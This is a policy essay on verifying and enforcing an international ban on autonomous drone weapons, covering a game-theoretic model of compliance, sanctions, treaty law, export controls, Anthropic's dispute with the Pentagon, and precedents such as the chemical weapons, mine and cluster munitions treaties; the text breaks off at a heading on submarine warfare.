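In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". The same chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, opposed a global ban, so the judgement supported the commission's preferred policy. But the commission did not treat the problem as permanent, and asked the Departments of Defense and Energy to develop technology that could show other countries that a weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive operational details.

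Altmann answers that governments have sometimes cited supposed verification problems to avoid arguing openly against arms control. That may be true of some governments, but it does not solve the technical problem. His stronger reply is the sealed-record scheme. He agrees that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone will never attack autonomously, and claims only that the scheme would let investigators establish afterwards, with adequate certainty, whether a person controlled an attack.

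The commission's statement is therefore too broad if it covers every possible rule, but it was a fair description of what existed in 2021. Altmann's scheme is sound in principle for weapons that survive their attacks, but much weaker for those that don't. In 2024 he still listed simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of cheating as work to be done. No state appears to have publicly tested the scheme since.

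Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Sealed records would fail this test in a sudden breakout by software update, because the treaty body might wait months for them. Wreckage provides evidence sooner. *The New York Times* published its account of the Zaporizhzhia attack about seven weeks afterwards, and Ukraine had found similar drones even earlier. An army under attack would probably recognise mass use within days or weeks, but it might need much longer to persuade neutral governments.

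Some newer proposals would build proof of compliance into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant processor that would accompany an AI chip and certify how the chip had been used, or block forbidden uses. In a drone, it might certify that the weapon waits for a human order. Aarne and Petrie call this application "quite speculative". They ask how to translate a treaty commitment into a rule that a machine can check, and how to stop an army from swapping the restricted chip for an unrestricted one when war breaks out. They designed the system mainly for powerful chips in data centres, but a drone can use a computer that costs about $100.

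Much of the other recent research also concerns large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a cryptographic method that took 803 seconds to produce a proof of a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A drone's recognition network is far smaller, but it has to analyse several pictures every second. Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, wrote in 2026 that arms control is "unprepared" for advanced AI in warfare. They propose, among other things, monitoring the computing power states use to develop military AI. This might reveal a large training programme for a command system, but training a program to recognise trucks takes too little computing power to stand out.

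States could try out sealed records before there is a treaty. Altmann suggests that they use the method to build confidence, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. Ukraine would be an obvious candidate, because it already films its strikes and says that people verify its targets. It could deposit a hash of each recording now and release selected recordings after the war. The trial would also measure how often jamming, broken equipment or exhausted crews leave an honest army without a record. Negotiators would need that figure before they could treat a missing record as a violation.

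## Why a state would comply and what happens if it does not

A government that already has autonomous weapons will keep to a ban if it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. In peacetime, a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter it, because it would lose years of its rival's restraint if caught, but in a war it fears losing, even certain detection may not deter it. Powerful states can block or evade most legal penalties. They cannot block retaliation in kind, but retaliation may destroy the ban as well as the violator's advantage.

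### When compliance pays

Game theorists model this choice as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every period, say every year, two rivals each decide whether to comply with the ban or cheat. Each of them receives

- T if it cheats while the other complies,
- R if both comply,
- P if both cheat,
- S if it complies while the other cheats,

where T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S. If they played only once, each would do better by cheating whatever the other did, although both prefer R to P. Repetition can change this, because a rival can respond the following year. A government gives next year's payoff a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, compared with this year's. The year after that has a weight of δ², and so on.

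Suppose that a violation is detected with probability *q* in each period, and that both sides cheat forever from then on. The condition for compliance follows in four steps.

1. A state that cheats once gains T − R in that period.
2. If its rival finds out, the state gets P instead of R in every later period, so it loses R − P each time.
3. Those losses add up to (R − P)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).
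4. The rival finds out with probability *q*, so compliance pays if *q*δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) is at least T − R.

Rearranging gives the smallest chance of detection that deters cheating:

*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

A state that planned to cheat every year until its rival noticed would face the same condition, because it would take the same gamble each year. The table gives the required *q* when R = 3 and P = 1.

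| Weight on the future (δ) | Required *q* if T = 5 | Required *q* if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No chance is high enough |

A state fighting for survival is the hardest to hold to a ban. The weight δ reflects a government's prospects as well as its patience, so if leaders think there is an even chance that their state will not exist next year, they can give next year's payoff a weight of at most about 0.5. With T = 5, only certain detection would deter them at that weight, and nothing would deter them if the weight were lower. Such a government probably also has a higher T, since autonomous weapons might save it from defeat.

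In this model, *q* is the chance that a violation leads to a response, so it depends on attribution as well as detection. If detection, attribution and response each have a 50% chance, *q* is 0.125. That is just enough to deter a state with a δ of 0.9, but not one with a δ of 0.85.

Slow evidence also weakens deterrence. Suppose a government's δ is 0.9 per month and proof of a violation takes six months to arrive. If the government violates the ban, it has six months of advantage before anyone responds. It gives the next six months a weight of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the required *q* rises from 0.11 to 0.88.

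### What the model leaves out

Some governments may not face a prisoner's dilemma. Russia reportedly leads in the mass use of AI drones, so it may prefer a war in which both sides use autonomous weapons (P) to one in which neither does (R). In that case, the threat that Ukraine would also abandon the ban would not deter it.

The model also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. If an honest state faced a 5% chance each period that a mistaken finding would end cooperation, it would gain less from complying. At δ = 0.9 and T = 5, the required *q* would nearly double, to 0.21. Rivals could reduce this problem by investigating before they respond, but that takes time.

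When a treaty has more than two members, ending cooperation because one cheated also punishes those that complied. Suppose ten states join a treaty, each has a 5% chance per year of cheating and getting caught, and a single case ends the ban for everyone. The ban would have a 60% chance of surviving the first year and less than a 1% chance of surviving ten. A treaty would last longer if only the victim and its allies responded, and only against the violator. But governments far from the fighting would then have little reason to impose penalties that also hurt themselves. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, conclude from historical cases that restraint is easier to achieve when fewer countries have to agree, which is a bad sign for banning a weapon that any maker of camera drones could build.

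Holdouts, possessor states that never join the treaty, make compliance less attractive for their neighbours. A party that borders a holdout faces that state's autonomous weapons without having any of its own. If this lowers the party's R from 3 to 2, the *q* needed to deter it from violating the ban at δ = 0.9 rises from 0.11 to 0.33, even though its rival inside the treaty has complied.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, and neither can do better by complying alone. Gan (2026) finds the same in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two powers that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. In that model, cooperation is also possible only for a limited time, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A secret advance would take less and less time, leaving the other side less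 time to respond. In an illustrative example, cooperation stays possible until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

A ban on autonomous weapons could have a similar time limit, although Gan's figures do not apply to drones. As armies fit more drones with guidance computers, a single software update would turn a larger force into autonomous weapons. States might therefore be able to sustain a ban when they sign it but not a few years later, unless their detection methods also improved.

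### Inspections that reveal too much

More inspections would raise *q*, but they could also help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state monitors another that might arm. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no agreement can work.

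They test this on three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but obstructed inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits without them. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. The rivalries in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the evidence rests partly on judgements about what leaders believed.

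Drones have the features that Coe and Vaynman say call for intrusive inspections. They are small, many workshops can make them quickly, and a forbidden one can look exactly like a permitted one. Inspectors who read the guidance software could work out which shapes it recognises, and so which decoys would fool it. Inspectors who visited a drone workshop would learn its address, and Russia could then attack it. Using inspectors from neutral countries would reduce this risk, but a government would still have to trust them with information that would be very valuable to its enemy.

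Sealed records of attacks partly solve the problem, because the army reveals nothing useful until months later. But the delay also gives a violator more time, and in the example above a six-month wait raised the required *q* to 0.88. A trusted intermediary could examine some records immediately and report only whether it had found a violation, though Russia and Ukraine would first have to agree on who that would be.

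Coe and Vaynman's model gives more reason for optimism than the simple repeated game in one respect. They show that if monitoring revealed only whether the other side was complying, rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitoring state can reward compliance with concessions on whatever the two sides are fighting about. A state at war might therefore give up autonomous weapons as part of a ceasefire or peace settlement, even if it would refuse a separate ban.

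According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can also enable rivals to agree on arms control.

### The Security Council and sanctions

Once investigators have proved a violation, other states can respond in several ways.

| Response | Who decides | Who can block or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
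| UN sanctions or force | Security Council | Any of the five permanent members |
| National sanctions | Individual governments; the EU's members jointly | Any EU member, for EU sanctions; countries that keep trading |
| Suspension of the treaty | The victim, or the other parties | Nobody, unless the treaty counts as humanitarian |
| Compensation | An international court or claims body | The violator, by refusing jurisdiction or payment |
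| War crimes trials | National courts or the International Criminal Court | Governments that shelter the suspects |
| Retaliation in kind | The victim | Nobody, although the law limits it |

The Security Council can oblige every UN member to impose sanctions, but it needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain on proposals for the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not on enforcement measures. Russia could therefore veto sanctions against itself, just as it vetoed a resolution in February 2022 that demanded its withdrawal from Ukraine. It can also protect its partners. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, although the sanctions stayed in force.

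If a permanent member vetoes action by the Security Council, the General Assembly can condemn a violator and recommend penalties, but it cannot compel any state to apply them. The Council would be more useful against a violator that no permanent member wanted to protect, but few of the states known to have autonomous weapons fit that description.

Governments can impose sanctions without the Council. In the repeated game, a sanction that follows detection lowers P, the violator's payoff after cooperation ends. If P falls from 1 to −1, the required probability of detection, *q*, halves. A state with a δ of 0.5 would then comply if it had an even chance of getting caught, whereas without the sanction only certain detection would deter it.

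This works only if the sanction depends on compliance. Western governments already impose heavy sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. If those stay in place whether or not Russia uses autonomous drones, they lower R and P by the same amount and give Russia no reason to obey a ban. To influence Russia, the sanctioning states would have to keep some measures in reserve or offer to lift existing ones. They would probably find it hard to justify offering to lift sanctions while Russia was still attacking Ukraine with other weapons. EU foreign policy sanctions also require unanimity, so one reluctant government can hold up a decision.

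### Suspending the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties respond to a material breach, which includes any violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The other parties can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party that the breach especially affects, such as a country under attack, can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator without the others' consent. Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers often cite disarmament treaties as an example of this last case, because one state's secret weapons can endanger all the others.

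The article makes an exception for provisions that protect people in treaties "of a humanitarian character". For example, a government may not mistreat prisoners of war in response to its enemy doing so. It is unclear whether the exception would cover a ban on autonomous weapons. A rule against machines that target people would probably qualify, since its purpose is to protect human beings. A limit on the number of autonomous anti-tank drones looks more like arms control.

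A two-tier treaty could contain both rules that a state may suspend when another state breaks the treaty and rules that it may not. If Russia broke the treaty, Ukraine might be free to exceed the limit on anti-tank drones but still have no right to use drones that hunt people. This would protect soldiers and civilians from a cycle of worsening violations, but states could no longer enforce the most important prohibition by threatening to respond in kind. Negotiators could at least prevent a dispute during a war by listing the provisions that a victim may suspend.

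Notice requirements could slow the response to a violation. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must give at least three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. A treaty on weapons that an army can convert in days would need to set a shorter notice period.

### Compensation and trials

A state that breaks a treaty has to stop the violation and make full reparation for the harm. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001, and courts treat many of them as customary law. An injured state can also take countermeasures, which means withholding something it owes the violator, but it may not use force or violate basic human rights in doing so.

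Compensation is slow even when a court has jurisdiction. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 for invading it, and the International Court of Justice did not set the compensation, $325 million, until 2022. If the loser refuses to comply, the winner can ask the Security Council to act, but any permanent member can veto the resolution. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment in favour of Nicaragua. A claim for damages is therefore unlikely to worry a permanent member much during a war, although other countries may hold some of its assets, which a later settlement could use.

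Criminal trials can punish individuals but not the state. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (ICC), does not make using an autonomous weapon a war crime in itself. Its members could add this crime, but the amendment would bind only those that accepted it. Prosecutors can already charge a commander with attacking civilians, whatever the weapon, if they can prove the necessary intent.

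Russia does not belong to the International Criminal Court, but the court has jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory. However, it has no police and cannot hold a trial without the accused. In March 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for President Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, but Mongolia, a member of the court, received him in September 2024 and did not arrest him. Ukrainians also have some protection from prosecution, because when Ukraine joined the court in January 2025, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its own citizens.

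Ukrainian courts have convicted captured Russian soldiers, but the people who prepare long-range drones work far from the front and are rarely captured. Prosecution is a more realistic threat for officers who hope to travel, or whose own government might one day try them. It could also discourage engineers and exporters in countries that criminalize violations of the ban.

### Retaliation in kind

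A state attacked with autonomous weapons can respond with its own without any other government's approval. Scharre and Lamberth think fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies "in the heat of war", but international disapproval does not. Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, so he has an insider's view of how armies think. The repeated game also relies on fear of reprisal, because its only punishment is that the rival stops complying too.

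The law restricts whom a state may attack in response to a violation. If the victim state has suspended the treaty, it can use autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers within the limits of humanitarian law. If it cannot suspend the relevant rule, using them would be a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to force the enemy back into compliance. Reprisals must be a last resort, stay proportionate and end when the enemy's violation ends. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians, so the deaths at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would not entitle Ukraine to send searching drones against petrol stations in Russian cities.

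A threat to retaliate deters only if the victim has something to retaliate with. Ukraine reportedly could not yet mass-produce AI drones in September 2026, so Russia had little to fear from a Ukrainian response in kind. A complying state could keep banned software ready in order to make its threat credible, but its rivals could easily mistake this for preparation to cheat.

Retaliation could also last longer than the violation that caused it. Both sides might agree to return to compliance after a fixed time, but a shorter punishment deters less. If retaliation lasted only three periods, the required *q* at δ = 0.9 and T = 5 would rise from 0.11 to 0.41. For the ban to be able to recover from a violation, the parties would have to detect violations almost four times as reliably.

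### Controls on chips and drone parts

Suppliers can make a violation harder by withholding parts. The main forum for coordinating such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus and includes Russia, so Russia can block new ones. Since 2022 the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan have therefore worked outside the Arrangement to coordinate many controls on exports to Russia, including processors. Investigators have still found Nvidia minicomputers and many other American components in Russian drones.

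Smuggling makes parts more expensive, but guidance computers are so cheap that this hardly matters. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and adding a guidance computer costs another $100. If 60% of guided drones hit their targets, each hit costs $1,000. If smuggling tripled the computer's price, each hit would cost about $1,330, still far less than the $2,500 per hit for unguided drones that hit 20% of the time. The computer would have to cost $1,000, ten times its normal price, before guidance stopped saving money.

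Exporters also cannot tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. The same processor can inspect crops or run terminal guidance, which the September 2026 text leaves outside its definition. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this as a general dilemma of arms control, in which states want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian benefits.

Controls on bulky or specialised parts have a better chance. A quadcopter needs four motors, so Russia's reported plan for 7 million FPV drones would require about 28 million motors, which are much harder to smuggle than a few crates of circuit boards. Cutting off motors would reduce the supply of all drones, including those a human operator controls, so it would be more a penalty for breaking the ban than a way to stop autonomy. It might make autonomy more attractive, because an army with fewer drones has a greater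 need for each one to hit its target.

China could impose this penalty more effectively than anyone else, because it dominates the supply of small motors, batteries and cameras. It used that power for another purpose in October 2024, when it sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio over sales to Taiwan, and Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone. But China makes autonomous weapons itself and has sold drone parts to both sides in the war in Ukraine, so it may have little interest in enforcing a ban.

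A country that fears losing access to foreign components can also prepare for it. Ukraine, which once needed Chinese components for nearly all its drones, had cut that share to around 38% by 2025. China could still disrupt production badly, since 38% of 5 million drones is 1.9 million, but its leverage has shrunk quickly. Export controls therefore seem most useful for delaying states and armed groups that have not yet started mass production. Against a state that already has the weapons, they might work for a year or two and then gradually lose their effect.

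### When a company refuses

Companies sometimes refuse military work even when the law allows it. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Other companies continued the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

A larger dispute began in autumn 2025 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's military contract terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. The dates below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross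 Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept, and threatens to declare it a security risk or compel it to supply Claude |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses |
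| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, rules the government's actions unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one |
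| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over its operations, and its official Emil Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the appeals court's majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

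The two designations had to be judged by different tests, because the law Lin applied defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that it had punished Anthropic for criticising its policy, while the appeals majority thought it had acted because the company rejected an essential contract term. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Former US officials made a similar argument in support of a rehearing, saying the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

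On 20 November, when the appeals court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The second designation stands in the meantime. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy from it, since Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

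The refusal kept Anthropic's terms intact, but it probably did little to limit what the Pentagon can do. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break. By April, generals were calling smaller AI companies (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). In September, the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business.

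A boycott fails if even one supplier is willing to do the work. If five companies could do it and each had an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refused would be 33%. But the companies are likely to influence each other. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that a refusal can spread, but the government's penalties give their employers a reason not to refuse.

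Refusals by companies like Anthropic also have little effect on cheap drones. A drone that recognises trucks needs a small image-recognition program, which many engineers can build from freely available software. A large language model is more useful for planning operations or proposing targets to officers. Anthropic cannot act as an inspector either. According to Lin's order, its restrictions were purely contractual, and it could not see how the military used its model.

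Companies in Russia or China have even less room to refuse, because they cannot count on independent courts to protect them from their governments. Voluntary refusals therefore restrain democracies more than their rivals, unless a treaty applies to both. A treaty would also narrow the phrase "all lawful uses" in the Pentagon's contract language. If the United States accepted a ban on certain autonomous weapons, the phrase would no longer cover using Claude or any other model in them, and a company could refuse without claiming a right to overrule the military.

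## How earlier bans fared against states that held the weapon

States have given up weapons they already owned, but mostly ones they could fight well without. When a weapon was more useful, its main owners usually stayed out of the treaty or broke the rules once a war began. Autonomous weapons are more like these useful weapons, although no earlier case matches them closely, because no earlier weapon could become legal or illegal through a software change.

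### Why some limits last

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control succeeds when states want a limit and can make it work. How much they want it depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of destabilising a crisis. For the limit to work, the rule has to be clear, armies have to be able to follow it in combat, and rivals have to be able to see whether they do. The number of states that must cooperate should also be small.

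Total bans have tended to outlast rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. Complicated rules have worked mainly in peacetime and between two parties, as in the American and Soviet missile treaties. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to have made little difference. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement from 1985, still limits exports that could help someone make chemical weapons. This record counts against the September 2026 text on autonomous weapons, which permits the weapons under "context-appropriate" human control and would require armies to apply that phrase in wartime.

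A weapon's military value is hard to judge without hindsight, and anyone who knows that a ban held may conclude too quickly that the weapon had little value. The table compares five cases on the same points.

| Weapon or practice | Who held it | Military value | Did the holders join? | How others checked | What followed a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | The great powers, from 1915 | Low against troops with masks, higher against people without | Nearly all, in stages from 1925 to the 1990s | No checks until 1997, then inspectors | Retaliation in 1915; air strikes and lost voting rights for Syria |
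| Anti-personnel mines | Most armies | Moderate; higher for a defender with a long border | Most, but not the United States, Russia or China | Members' own reports and a campaigners' monitor | Criticism |
| Cluster munitions | Dozens of armies | High against spread-out troops | Some, mainly in Europe | Members' own reports and a campaigners' monitor | No confirmed use by a member |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | The major navies | Very high | Yes | No inspectors, but sinkings were hard to hide | Retaliation; a conviction that did not add to the sentence |
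| Blinding lasers | Almost nobody | Low | Yes | No checks | No confirmed breach |

### Chemical weapons

The first ban on gas failed in the first war that tested it. In 1899 European powers agreed not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the Allied trenches. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. It had already fired gas shells twice, but they had not worked. Within months Britain was using chlorine too. A government could make a similar defence under the September text by claiming that its commander had picked the "specific group of targets".

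The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to use them in retaliation. By then armies had learned that gas caused terrible suffering but killed few soldiers who had protective gear. Gas caused about 90,000 of the First World War's 17 million deaths. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet none of them used gas against the others on any significant scale in battle. The United States did not even ratify the protocol until 1975. Italy and Japan did use gas against countries that could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China.

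The bombing of cities is a good comparison because the same governments fought the same war and feared retaliation in both cases. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all promised President Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians. Germany bombed Polish cities anyway, but it held back against Britain until August 1940, when German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and soon both air forces were attacking cities deliberately.

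Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on "no gas", but "some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom, as limits on bombing did. Leaders could also keep gas in depots under central control, while bomber crews had to make their own judgements over enemy territory. A rule about human control resembles the limits on bombing in both respects, because human control is a matter of degree and the soldiers who launch a drone may also choose its mode.

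The strongest precedent for disarming states that already hold a weapon is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It prohibits possession as well as use, and members must declare their stocks and let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction. By July 2023, the inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, 72,304 tonnes in all (OPCW, 2023). Russia and the United States had owned more than nine tenths of it.

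Destroying the stockpiles declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention took 26 years, and the United States finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline without penalty. The United States and Russia both had other weapons they considered more useful, so inspectors were largely confirming a decision the owners had already made. No such decision is in sight for autonomous weapons, since armies are buying more drones that could become autonomous. Inspectors could also watch a drone being destroyed without knowing whether a copy of its software survived elsewhere.

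Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but Bashar al-Assad's government then broke the convention by continuing to use chemical weapons, often against unprotected civilians. Many of the later attacks involved chlorine, which members may keep for industrial use. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018.

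Russia protected Syria at the UN Security Council in 2017 by vetoing the renewal of an international investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks there. It had no veto in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members can decide by a two-thirds majority. They voted in 2018 to let the inspectorate identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Assad nevertheless stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

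Chlorine poses much the same problem as the hobbyist computers in Russian drones, because nobody can confiscate every ordinary product that has a military use. Negotiators could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule, which let members suspend Syria's voting rights over Russia's objection. Under the CCW's consensus rule, Russia could have blocked the suspension.

### Anti-personnel mines

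The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 won wide acceptance without the largest powers. Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by campaigners, counted 166 members and 31 states outside, including the United States, Russia and China. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which cites the following year's edition, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The treaty has no standing inspectorate. Members report on their own stocks, and the campaigners look for evidence that contradicts those reports.

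The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for years it behaved much as if it had. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones and sent none abroad until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. This is some of the best evidence that a stigma can restrain a state outside a treaty. But the United States also fought few battles in those years that required holding a long front against a large army, so it gave up little by not using mines. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets American forces use some types of banned mine anywhere in the world.

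The states that left the Mine Ban Treaty were those that most feared a Russian invasion. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Of the six NATO members that border Russia by land, only Norway remains in the treaty. The treaty has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined in the meantime, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

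None of the five broke a rule by leaving, and the other members did little more than express "regret". Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. The five made up only about 3% of the membership, but they were among the members with the most reason to want the weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise keep most of its members and still lose those whose conduct matters most.

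Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. The other members declared in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently by drone. No ally appears to have cut its military aid over the mines. The clause against leaving in wartime achieved little because the governments that could have penalised Ukraine wanted it to win.

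Anti-personnel mines are a good analogy for autonomous drones in that they are cheap, help a smaller army hold a long front, and kill without anyone choosing the victim. But a state that leaves the mine treaty has to replace the mines it destroyed. Finland had scrapped about a million and now needs factories to make more, which gives its neighbours time to notice. If it had left a treaty on autonomous weapons instead, it might have needed only a few days to load new software.

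Campaigners against mines also had evidence that autonomous weapons may not produce. Mines stay in the ground after a war and maim farmers and children decades later. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, according to ABC News, just over half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which do not belong to the treaty. A drone that finds no target usually crashes or explodes within hours. People attacked by an autonomous drone may never learn that no human chose them, so it could be harder to arouse public anger at the method of attack.

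### Cluster munitions

The ban on cluster munitions has 111 member states, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026). Members such as Britain, France and Germany gave up real stocks. Together the members have destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, and no member is confirmed to have used one since the treaty was adopted. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine never joined.

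Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war without breaching the treaty. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023, after obtaining written promises that Ukraine would not fire them into cities and would record where it used them. Canada and Spain, both members of the treaty, publicly opposed the transfer. The stigma thus influenced how Ukraine received the weapons but did not prevent the deliveries. Wan and colleagues write that the treaty has imposed "real reputational costs" on users. They do not measure the damage, and it evidently did not deter either army from using the weapons openly.

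In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It had no cluster munitions, but it no longer wanted to rule out a weapon that might help it resist a Russian invasion. Three months later it gave notice that it would leave the mine ban treaty as well. Scharre and Lamberth think the success of the mine ban made the cluster munitions ban possible. One exit may likewise encourage another, although fear of Russia is enough to explain both of Lithuania's.

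A ban on autonomous weapons would resemble the ban on cluster munitions in which states join and which stay out. As with cluster munitions, both sides in the largest current war use autonomous weapons, and the most powerful states want to keep them. But cluster munitions are easier to recognise. Unexploded bomblets and casing fragments can show what kind of weapon an army fired, while a drone's wreckage may not show whether a human chose its target.

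The definition of a cluster munition excludes some weapons that find their own targets, which may surprise anyone who takes the treaty as a model. Scharre and Lamberth note that the mine and cluster treaties open with the words "never under any circumstances" but put complicated exceptions into their definitions. The cluster treaty exempts a munition that has fewer than ten bomblets if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which meets this test, releases two submunitions that search the ground for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. In 2008, negotiators treated a sensor that finds its own target as part of a safeguard, because it made the weapon less likely to scatter duds across a field.

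### Submarine attacks on merchant ships

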